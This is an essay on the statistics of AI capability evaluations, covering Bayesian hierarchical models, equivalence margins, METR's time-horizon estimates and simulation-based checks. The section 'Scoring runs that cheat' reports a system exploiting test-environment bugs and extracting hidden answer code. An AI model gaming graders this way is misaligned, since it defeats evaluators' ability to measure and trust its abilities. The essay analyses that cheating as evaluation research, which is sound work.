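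Arawjo thinks the distinction between confidence and credible intervals matters little for practical decisions, partly because the two usually agree in large datasets. They can also agree in small ones, such as 12 passes in 40, where a uniform prior gives a credible interval of about 18% to 46%, almost the same as the Wilson confidence interval. Someone who reads the Wilson interval as a range that probably contains the true success rate is therefore roughly assuming that all rates were equally plausible before the test. That assumption may be harmless, but it is a poor one if 20 similar systems have all scored below 10%.

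Hierarchical models can use such knowledge, but their results are harder to explain. Because of shrinkage, a reader who counts 12 passes in 40 may see an estimate of 22% and suspect an error. The prior also needs a justification that a non-specialist can follow. "Half-normal with a scale of 0.1" means little to a policymaker, but they could judge a statement such as "we expected success rates in different task families to be within a few points of each other".

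Effects on the log-odds scale are similarly hard to interpret. Luettgau and colleagues plot the effects of reasoning effort in logits, the units of log-odds. Readers can't tell from the plot how much the success rate changes, because that depends on the starting rate. The evaluator can avoid this by using the statistical model to predict success rates with and without the change, for stated systems and tasks, and reporting those rates.

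Luettgau and colleagues rate both approaches as moderately difficult to interpret. They see an advantage in using a single posterior for every question, while a conventional analysis may need several tests and corrections for multiple comparisons. That advantage depends on computing the right quantity from the posterior.

### Overlap does not measure equivalence

To compare two systems, Luettgau and colleagues look at the highest posterior density interval of each, the narrowest range that holds 95% of the posterior. They conclude that the systems

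- perform differently if the intervals do not overlap;
- perform equivalently if one interval lies entirely inside the other;
- cannot yet be ranked if the intervals overlap partly.

They present the second conclusion as a great advantage over significance tests, because a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two systems are equal.

The first conclusion is safe but stricter than necessary. The third is wrong for the systems at 60% and 66%. Their intervals partly overlap, but with flat priors the probability that B is better is about 98%.

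The second conclusion is the most dangerous because, under this rule, an evaluator could make a new system look equivalent to an old one by testing it less. Suppose system A passes 600 of 1,000 items and system B passes 14 of 20. With uniform priors, A's interval is about 57% to 63% and B's is about 48% to 85%. The rule would declare them equivalent, but B's interval contains A's only because B attempted so few items. As Cumming, Fidler and Vaux note in *Error bars in experimental biology*, larger samples give narrower intervals.

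The correct method uses the posterior of the difference and a margin, the smallest difference that would matter to the decision. It has three steps:

1. Choose the margin before seeing the results.
2. In each MCMC draw, subtract A's success rate from B's. Using the same draw for both keeps any correlation between the two estimates.
3. Count the share of draws in which the difference is above the margin, within it on either side of zero, or below it.

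The probabilities are simple to calculate for independent results. With a margin of 5 points, they are:

| Results for A and B | Overlap rule | B ahead by more than 5 points | Within 5 points | A ahead by more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 66%, standard errors of 2 points | Inconclusive | 64% | 36% | Below 0.1% |
| 60% and 61%, standard errors of 1 point | Inconclusive | 0.2% | 99.8% | Below 0.1% |
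| 600 of 1,000 and 14 of 20 | Equivalent | 64% | 26% | 10% |

The rule misses the one pair that is equivalent by this standard, and it classifies as equivalent a pair that probably differs by more than the margin. The margin also matters in the first row, where B is almost certainly better than A but much less certain to be better by enough to affect a decision.

A simple estimator can also show equivalence. In the second row, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −1.8 to 3.8 points, entirely within the margin. Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If two systems both score 60% on separate sets of items, each set needs about 740 items for the 95% interval for the difference to fit within 5 points of zero.

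### A biology trial with two different results

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how a simple and a hierarchical analysis of the same study can seem to contradict each other. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with the internet alone or with language models as well. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus.

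Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A later Bayesian analysis found that language models increased success on a typical task about 1.4 times. A reader who sees only the first result may conclude that language models don't help novices, while one who sees only the second may conclude that they help by 40%. The full results support neither conclusion:

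| Outcome | Analysis | Success rate with language models divided by rate without | 95% interval | Probability that the ratio exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Not applicable |
| All three core tasks | Hierarchical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 77.8% |
| A typical new task | Hierarchical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 85.5% |

The raw result is compatible with both a large benefit and a large harm. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were far lower. They later calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" therefore means that the trial could not settle the question.

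Most of the gap comes from the method, because the first and middle rows have the same outcome and differ only in method. The raw ratio depends on the nine people who succeeded. If five people with language models and four without had succeeded, it would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. The statistical model also uses results from all five tasks in the trial, and the group with language models did better on four of them. The remaining step, from 1.32 to 1.42, comes from estimating the ratio for a hypothetical new task.

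The model's estimates depend on the tasks being similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effects on others. Partial pooling across tasks scored only slightly better in cross-validation than separate effects for each task (−309.0 against −310.8, where higher is better). There is also a practical reason to expect the effects to differ, because language models gave useful instructions for cell culture but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, the one task on which the language-model group did worse. The alternative statistical models gave similar overall estimates but different ones for individual tasks, so the overall estimate is more trustworthy than the estimate for any one task.

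An 85.5% probability that the ratio exceeds 1 can also sound stronger than it is, because it includes even trivial benefits. A policymaker may care more about whether language models at least double the success rate. If the logarithm of the ratio has a roughly normal posterior, the published intervals imply that the probability of at least doubling is about 13% for a typical new task and 7% for the core sequence. The same approximation closely reproduces the published probabilities of exceeding 1, so it should be adequate here. Readers also need the baseline rate to judge the size of a benefit. With a 6.6% success rate without language models, a ratio of 1.32 means about two more successes per hundred people.

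The paper's abstract gives the registered result first and labels the Bayesian analysis as post hoc, which is the right order. It leaves out the model's estimate for the registered outcome, without which a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the change of question. A short summary could include all three figures:

Four of 77 novices with language models and five of 76 without them completed the core tasks, too few to show whether the models helped. An exploratory analysis of all five tasks estimated a success ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a typical new task (0.74 to 2.62). Both intervals include 1, the ratio that would mean no effect.

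The summary should also say that the trial tested models from mid-2025, because the researchers warn against using its results as an estimate of worst-case risk from frontier systems.

### A format for reporting both analyses

An evaluator can prevent much of this confusion by publishing the simple and hierarchical results together. Suppose a system passes 12 of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and a developer has promised extra safeguards if the true success rate exceeds 25%. In the system's other task families, success rates average 15% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A simplified model that treats these two figures as known gives a Beta(7.5, 42.5) prior, and the report could look like this:

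| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | 12 of 40 cybersecurity tasks passed, with one run each (30%) |
| Estimand | Generalized accuracy: the expected success rate on new cybersecurity tasks of the same kind |
| Simple interval | 18% to 45% (95% Wilson interval) |
| Model estimate | 22%, with a 95% credible interval of 14% to 31% and about one chance in five of exceeding 25% |
| Reason for the gap | The other task families had lower success rates, and the model gives them as much weight as 50 extra cybersecurity tasks |

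The last row is the most important. With a uniform prior, the probability of exceeding the threshold would be about four in five, so the decision depends on whether the other families are a good guide to cybersecurity. A security expert can judge that without knowing any Bayesian statistics. For example, if the developer trained the system specifically for cybersecurity, the other families are probably a poor guide.

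The evaluator should also show how the answer changes under another reasonable assumption. If the standard deviation between families is 10 points instead of 5, the estimate rises to 27% and the probability of exceeding the threshold rises to about 58%. If the gap in another report comes from different weights instead of pooling, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score, the evaluator should state that in the last row.

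When the choice of analysis changes the decision, running more tasks is often the best way to resolve the disagreement. If the system went on to pass 60 of 200 cybersecurity tasks, the probability that its true pass rate exceeds 25% would be about 76% under the original model and 95% with a uniform prior. Both analyses would then favour the extra safeguards.

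## Where mistakes enter each kind of analysis

Running more tasks can settle a disagreement between two analyses only if neither contains a mistake. A mistake can enter and change the result at more steps in a hierarchical model than in a simple estimator.

### Four steps and seven steps

A simple analysis gets from the runs to a published score in four steps:

| Step | Realistic mistake | Would anyone notice? |
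|---|---|---|
| Data coding | Ten of 100 runs crash because a server fails, and the evaluator scores them as failures. A system that passed 45 of the other 90 gets 45% instead of 50%. | Only someone who reads the transcripts |
| Weights | The evaluator averages over all items, although the question concerns two equally important domains of very different sizes. | Yes, if the report states the weights |
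| Standard error | The evaluator uses the formula for independent items on ten families of similar items. | Probably not, because 5.0 points looks as plausible as the correct 12.6 |
| Summary | A chart shows bars of one standard error without a label. | Few readers would |

A hierarchical analysis has at least seven:

| Step | Realistic mistake | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Data coding | The analyst sorts one column of a table but not the others, which puts items in the wrong families. | Probably not, because the model simply finds that families hardly differ |
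| Weights | The overall mean counts two domains equally, although one makes up 90% of actual use. | Only if the report says what the mean describes |
| Likelihood | The model gives every run in a family the same success probability, although the tasks differ. | Only in a comparison of the model's predictions with the data |
| Priors | The analyst copies "normal(0, 0.01)" from JAGS, an older MCMC program, into Stan. In JAGS this means a standard deviation of 10, and in Stan it means 0.01. | No, because the effect comes out near zero with good diagnostics |
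| Parameterization | The analyst uses the centred form for families with few results. | Usually, through divergences |
| Sampler | The chains are too short. | Usually, through R-hat and effective sample size |
| Summary | The analyst converts the average log-odds to a probability and presents it as the success rate on new tasks. | No, although this gave 73% instead of 65% in an earlier example |

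Software automatically warns about problems in only two of the seven steps, the parameterization and the sampler. A mistake in the coding, the prior or the summary can change the answer just as much, but the program will finish without a warning.

An analysis with few steps can rest on as many unstated assumptions as one with many. The plain standard error formula assumes that items are independent, but analysts don't have to state that assumption and no program tests it. An analyst who builds a hierarchical model at least has to decide whether to include families of related items. However, a colleague can recompute the simple analysis in minutes, and would probably find a wrong standard error sooner than a misread prior.

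The number of steps also doesn't measure how much a mistake at each one changes the result. The time horizon, a measure published by the nonprofit evaluator METR, allows a comparison on real data. METR has released its code and results, publicly corrected a mistake and tried many alternative analyses, and outsiders have fitted their own models.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a system has an even chance of success. Task length is measured by how long people take, not how long the system works. METR's current suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people between a second and more than 20 hours.

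METR fits a logistic regression to each system's results, usually about eight attempts per task. If t is the human time for a task, the model is

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t).

The curve crosses 50% where t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β is the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. Each task is weighted by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single tasks. The intervals come from a bootstrap over families, tasks and attempts. The method is more complex than an average but simpler than a hierarchical model, because it fits each system separately and gives all tasks of the same length the same difficulty.

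The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so this horizon lies 1.39/β doublings below h. If the 50% horizon is 4 hours, a slope of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon 2.3 doublings lower, at about 48 minutes, and a slope of 0.4 puts it 3.5 doublings lower, at about 22 minutes. Anything that flattens the curve can therefore halve the 80% horizon without changing the 50% horizon.

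With only two parameters, the curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. A system can therefore get better at hard tasks and receive a lower 80% horizon as a result, as one of the original paper's main authors points out in a note for METR on the paper's limitations. The author would prefer a more flexible curve but gives several reasons for keeping the simple one: it is easy to understand, the suite has too few tasks to fit many more parameters, and reproducing the analysis already takes about 300,000 regressions, mostly for the bootstrap.

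Definitions that depend even more on the slope can fail entirely. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses one whose denominator approaches zero as an AI system's slope approaches the human slope.

### The regularization mistake

The statistician Alexander Barry describes the mistake in a note of 20 March 2026 for METR (2026). The program should have chosen the h and β that maximize the weighted log-likelihood. Until 3 March, it instead maximized

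10 × log-likelihood − β².

The second term regularizes the regression by penalizing steep slopes, which has the same effect as a normal prior on β centred on zero. The regression therefore had a prior that favoured flat curves, although it appeared to have none.

A flatter curve raises a strong system's 50% horizon because most of the system's informative results come from tasks shorter than the horizon. For example, if a system passes 80% of one-hour tasks, a curve through that point reaches 50% at 5.0 hours with a slope of 0.6 and at 5.7 hours with a slope of 0.55. For weak systems, most results come from tasks longer than the horizon, so a flatter curve crosses 50% earlier. The 80% horizon was generally too low for all systems.

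The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier ones. Barry doesn't say how METR discovered the problem. It would not have been apparent from the output, because a penalized regression converges normally and produces a plausible curve. METR's program still contains the penalty, but now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the penalty negligible.

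### Other curves and noisy human times

Barry then looked for other choices that might matter as much, mainly using the horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. That model had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours, so its estimate depended most on assumptions about tasks longer than those in the suite.

The logistic curve itself distorts horizon estimates. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the predicted success rate was 99.9%, compared with 3.0 if it was 95%. Flattening the whole curve reduces these losses, so fitting the model flattens it. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

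The alternatives included

- a common slope for all systems;
- a ceiling of 99.5% on the success rate;
- a beta-binomial version with the same ceiling;
- curves with other shapes, including a Weibull survival curve;
- fits that minimize squared error;
- smoothed averages that assume no particular formula.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across these methods, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of 2. For recent systems in general, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

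Barry compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The common slope did best on both measures of error. Barry had first tried partial pooling, which pulled each system's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger, up to the limit where all systems share one slope. This suggests that some regularization would have helped if METR had pulled the slopes towards their average instead of towards zero.

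Two outside critiques give reasons to doubt that success falls smoothly with the logarithm of human time. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks in the original suite, but its fitted horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours. The original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to replace the straight line with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizons also predicted held-out results better.

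The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. For tasks that no person completed under timed conditions, METR uses a researcher's estimate, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, since the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates.

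Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no noise. The note for METR gives the adjusted horizons of Opus 4.6 and the percentage changes, from which the unadjusted ones follow:

| Curve | 50% horizon, unadjusted | 50% horizon, adjusted | 80% horizon, unadjusted | 80% horizon, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
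| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic with common slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

The adjusted 50% horizons are much closer together, so part of the disagreement between curves may come from how noise affects each curve. The adjustment is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

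### A Bayesian reanalysis and the reply

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, uses Stan to fit a hierarchical model to METR's results. It is a Bayesian item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, but each task's difficulty is the same for every system.

METR's data cannot show what kind of growth is under way. Steady exponential growth, two accelerating curves and one that levels off all fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. Under steady growth, the 50% horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 (a 95% credible interval). Under one of the accelerating curves, it does so between July 2028 and March 2032. Under the curve that levels off, it almost never reaches 125 years.

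A METR researcher replied that the alternatives would probably fit poorly if the analysis went back to 2019. The author added the older systems and again found little difference in fit, and a bend that no smooth curve captured well. Korenblit, a data science student who extended the model to include errors in the human times, placed the bend in early 2024. The version with a bend fitted only slightly better than steady growth.

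The post's cross-validation scores are a weak test of the trend's shape across systems. They measure how well the model predicts one result when it is fitted to data that include the same system's other results, and the trend's shape hardly affects that. Predicting the newest systems from the older ones would be more informative, but there are few systems to test. The conclusion that the data don't settle the trend's shape therefore seems sound, and a forecast that relies on one curve needs some other justification for that curve.

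The second conclusion is that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on the difference between a task of average difficulty and one chosen at random. The system with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% chance of passing a 48-minute task of average difficulty. But if half the tasks of any length are 2 log-odds easier than average and half are 2 harder, it passes only 66% of all 48-minute tasks, because the hard half lowers the average more than the easy half raises it. Its average pass rate is 80% when tasks are about 14 minutes long. At 50% the two effects cancel, so the horizon is 4 hours for both a task of average difficulty and a random one.

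Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed another third. The post assumed that METR's horizons describe typical tasks and so ignore this variation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen one. METR's own estimate was 15 minutes.

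The METR researcher objected that METR's curve is closer to the second, random-task definition, because it is fitted to the results of all tasks at each length, and the differences in their difficulty already make it flatter. Barry agreed. The post's author accepted that METR's method does not estimate the typical horizon, but doubted that it matches the random-task definition either.

Barry also built a Bayesian model using the random-task definition. It gave recent leading systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The post's model put the 80% horizon of what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. The two Bayesian models estimated the same measure, but their results differed from METR's by large factors in opposite directions.

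Barry suspected that differences in how the two models handled human times explained much of the gap. The post's model uses a single spread for the difference between a task's human time and its difficulty for AI. This spread also absorbs errors in estimated human times, which makes tasks of equal length look more varied in difficulty and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed. The two models also used different versions of METR's data, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. The post's author also let AI coding tools choose the priors and did not test others.

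The claim of a tenfold error is therefore unproven. METR's 80% horizons are still much less certain than its 50% horizons, because they depend on the slope, the spread of difficulty and which definition the reader uses.

### The choice of tasks

Barry considers the task distribution a more important source of uncertainty than any of the analysis choices. The published figures mostly support this:

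| Choice | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on the slope | Up to 20% lower for recent systems |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent systems |
| Adjusting for noise in human times | 25% to 40% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
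| Moving from the first task suite to the current one | 55% higher for GPT-5, 57% lower for a version of GPT-4 |
| Resampling families, tasks and attempts | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |

A few tasks can strongly affect an estimate. Opus 4.6's 40% drop came almost entirely from a handful of public machine learning tasks on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The effects of separate analysis choices can also add up. With only private tasks and an adjustment for noise, all four curves in the earlier comparison give Opus 4.6 a horizon between 5.1 and 5.6 hours, less than half the published 12 hours.

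In January 2026, METR reported how its estimates changed when it replaced its original 170 tasks with the current 228. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because the estimated horizons of older systems fell and those of newer systems rose. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more.

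The bootstrap accounts for the uncertainty from sampling tasks like those in the suite, but not for how results would differ on other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer visually. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's data on internal use, that horizons are also far shorter for the messier work inside companies. That criticism concerns the estimand, so fitting a better curve to the existing tasks would not address it.

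METR's later work focuses on the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, includes appendices on estimating task difficulty and diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. One required AI systems to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

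### Scoring runs that cheat

Data coding, the first step in both kinds of analysis, has the largest known effect on a horizon. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's tasks than any other public system METR had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the system extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

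The evaluator has to decide how to score such runs. If a system passes two runs of a task honestly, fails two and cheats on four, its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator discards those runs. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon all three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
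| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest, while the regularization mistake changed horizons by at most a fifth. Each rule for handling cheating also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures what the system achieved without cheating, which may understate its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success also measures the ability to get past a grader. Discarding the runs requires the remaining ones to be representative, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a high horizon.

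More sophisticated statistics can't resolve this, because a hierarchical model would also take the scores as given. The usual interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates, since the bootstrap resamples runs only after someone has scored them. The scores also depend on detecting cheating. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs, but any cheating they miss counts as success. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing systems.

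## Testing a model on simulated data

Nobody knows the true time horizon of an AI system, so METR and its critics can't show directly whose estimate is closer. With simulated data, the analyst chooses the true success rates, generates random results from them and runs the analysis on those results. Any gap between the estimate and the chosen rate comes from either the analysis or chance, and repeating the simulation many times separates the two.

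A critic of a hierarchical model would first test the prior, which they can do before the evaluation produces any results. They would then test the program, and finally simulate situations that the model leaves out.

### Prior predictive checks

A prior predictive check simulates data from the prior, without using the real data. According to *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, a guide to the Bayesian analysis library ArviZ, the analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from each draw and compares the simulated data with what experts know about the field. If the simulated data look unrealistic, the analyst changes the prior or the likelihood and starts again.

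Whole simulated datasets are hard to judge by eye. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) describes a simpler check in which the analyst picks one summary number, decides which values would be plausible and sees how often the simulated values fall in that range.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, and their own model for coding and reasoning shows why they are needed. The latest version of their paper still gives the spread between the two domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. An obvious summary number is the gap between the domains. Under this prior, the gap has the same distribution as 0.14 × u × z, where u and z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The paper doesn't include the following calculation, but it needs only that formula:

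- Half of all simulated gaps are below 0.05 log-odds, or about 1.3 percentage points for success rates near 50%.
- 95% of them are below 0.31 log-odds, or about 8 points.
- A gap of at least 1.78 log-odds, the size observed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has a probability of slightly less than one in a million.

An evaluator could have rejected this prior without seeing any results, because the same system often scores very differently on different benchmarks. The table compares this prior with wider ones. The last column uses the earlier example of ten items per domain and a normal approximation.

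| Prior on the spread between domains | Probability of a gap of at least 1.78 | Estimated gap after 5 of 10 and 8 of 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | Below one in a million | Under 1 point |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 3% | About 8 points |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 15% | About 14 points |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 20% | About 14 points |

The exponential prior comes from an example in HiBayES's documentation. The software's default two-level model uses half-normal priors, and the documentation suggests exponential ones for three-level models when the half-normal priors are "too informative".

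The GAIA model in the paper has similar problems. It uses the same half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the spread between difficulty levels, although the levels exist because some tasks are much harder than others. Its prior on the concentration φ also makes all-or-nothing tasks fairly unlikely, although they are common in agent evaluations. For an expected success rate of 50%, the beta distribution of success probabilities is U-shaped only if φ is below 2, which has a probability of 18% under the prior. GAIA probably has enough data to outweigh both priors, but a small evaluation might not.

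A prior can also be too wide. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 on the log-odds scale puts 65% of its probability on success rates below 1% or above 99%, even though it may look neutral.

HiBayES's software draws a prior predictive plot, which the user approves or rejects. Users with many models can switch off this step and look at the plots after the runs finish. Even a careful user could approve the prior for coding and reasoning by looking at the wrong plot. In a plot of a single domain, about 95% of the simulated success rates lie between 10% and 90%, which looks harmless. Only a plot of the gap between the domains would show the problem.

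The analyst should not use a prior that makes a realistic result almost impossible. A reasonable rule is to reject a prior if fewer than 1% of simulated datasets have a gap as large as one experts would find unsurprising. The analyst should apply this rule before seeing the real results, since otherwise they could adjust the prior until it gives the answer they want.

### Parameter recovery

The next check tests whether the program can recover parameter values that the analyst already knows. The analyst chooses the values, simulates an evaluation with the planned numbers of systems, families, items and runs, and fits the model to the results. If the analyst prepares the simulated data the same way as the real data, this check can expose mistakes that produce no warning, such as the sorting mistake that puts items in the wrong families.

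One successful recovery proves little, as Talts, Betancourt and colleagues point out in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). Suppose the true value is 0, the prior is a standard normal distribution, and a single measurement with a standard deviation of 1 happens to be 3. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 2.9 and misses the true value. A faulty program that uses variances of 10 instead of 1 gives an interval from −2.9 to 5.9, which contains it. The correct program seems to fail and the faulty one seems to work. (The paper's own example uses a measurement of 2.1 and misstates the standard deviations. With the right ones, the correct interval would contain the true value.)

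Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, note that analysts usually judge by eye whether a model recovers the true values. It is better to repeat the simulation and count how often the model's 95% interval contains the true value. In 200 simulations, it should do so about 190 times, and fewer than 184 would be hard to explain by chance.

Partial pooling shrinks an exceptional family's estimate toward the overall mean, so its interval contains the true value less often, even if the program is correct. A test of the program should therefore draw new family effects for each simulation and measure coverage over all families. Coverage for exceptional families is a separate question about the model's assumptions.

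An interval can contain the true value just because it is very wide, so among methods with the right coverage, Bürkner and colleagues recommend the one with the narrowest intervals. They also use simulations to estimate statistical power when no formula is available.

The analyst should not use the analysis if coverage is clearly too low for a quantity they plan to publish, or if the estimate hardly moves when they change the true value. The second problem would occur with HiBayES's narrow prior and ten items per domain.

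### Simulation-based calibration

Parameter recovery tests the program at the few true values that the analyst happens to choose. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) instead draws the true values from the prior. HiBayES's list of built-in checks includes neither method, so its users have to write their own code for both. The algorithm from Talts and colleagues has five steps:

1. Draw a true value for every parameter from the prior.
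2. Simulate a dataset from these values.
3. Fit the model to the dataset and keep, say, 99 posterior draws.
4. For each parameter, count how many of the 99 draws are below the true value. This count is the rank, which can be anything from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat the first four steps several hundred times and plot a histogram of the ranks for each parameter.

If the program is correct, the true value and the posterior draws come from the same distribution given the simulated data, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the draws. With 400 simulations and 20 bars, each bar should contain about 20 ranks, and 99% of bars should contain between 10 and 32.

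Correlation between MCMC draws pushes ranks towards the two ends of their range. Talts and colleagues therefore keep only some of the draws. For example, if 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of 100, they keep every tenth draw.

The shape of the histogram indicates what is wrong:

| Shape of the histogram | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Flat | None that this test can detect |
| High in the middle | The program's posteriors are too wide |
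| High at both ends | The posteriors are too narrow, or the draws are still correlated |
| Too many low ranks | The estimates are too high |
| Too many high ranks | The estimates are too low |

SBC can catch the misread JAGS prior from the earlier list of mistakes. Talts and colleagues tested a milder version of this mistake by simulating data with a prior standard deviation of 10 and fitting the model with a prior standard deviation of 1. The resulting histogram was high at both ends. SBC catches the mistake only if the analyst writes the simulator separately, because a simulator that copies the misread prior would match the faulty program and produce a flat histogram.

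The method also detects sampling problems. Talts and colleagues used it on the eight-schools data and found that the centred form was biased, while the non-centred form passed. They also tested INLA, a fast method based on the Laplace approximation, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. The histogram looked flat after 1,000 simulations, but a more sensitive plot showed a small bias. They considered INLA adequate for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country with a prevalence of 0.1%, where most samples would contain no cases. Evaluations of dangerous tasks that models rarely complete produce similar data, so an analyst who uses a fast approximation for them should test it this way.

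SBC that ranks only the parameters cannot detect a program that ignores the data and returns the prior, because the true value and the draws still come from the same distribution and every parameter's histogram is flat. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by also ranking the likelihood, the probability of the simulated data under each set of parameter values. The data are usually more probable under the true values than under random draws from the prior, so with such a program the true values would rank too high. This can also reveal a program that drops part of the data, such as the results of one task family.

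SBC can also miss errors because it averages over the whole prior. Its histogram can look flat even if a program fails for a small range of parameter values, or overestimates in one range and underestimates in another. Säilynoja and colleagues developed a version that focuses on values compatible with the real data. It draws the true values from the posterior, simulates a second dataset from them and refits the model to the real and simulated data together. In a test with 50 groups of five observations, this version detected problems with both the centred and the non-centred form, while ordinary SBC found none even after many simulations.

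SBC takes a lot of computation because it fits the model hundreds of times, but the fits can run in parallel. Talts and colleagues needed at most a few hours on computing clusters for each of their examples, and they note that even a few simulations can reveal gross errors. If the histogram for a published quantity has a clear slope or U shape, the analyst should find the cause before continuing the analysis.

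A flat histogram shows only that the program computes the right posterior under the model's own assumptions. A model with HiBayES's narrow prior for coding and reasoning would pass, because SBC would simulate only domains with nearly equal success rates. Modrák and colleagues stress that SBC cannot reveal a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the real data.

### Simulations that break the assumptions

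The analyst can test the model's assumptions by simulating data from a different process and fitting the original model to it. The table gives three examples, each with 100 results and a true success rate of 50%. It shows the coverage of a 95% interval computed as if all 100 results were independent and had the same success probability. The normal formula and a Bayesian model with a uniform prior give the same coverage.

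| Broken assumption | Simulated data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated items | 20 different items, each included five times with identical results | 50% |
| All-or-nothing items | 10 items with ten runs each, where an item passes either every run or none | 25% |
| Shared tool failure | Ten batches of ten runs, where each batch has a 10% chance of an outage that makes all its runs fail | 74% |

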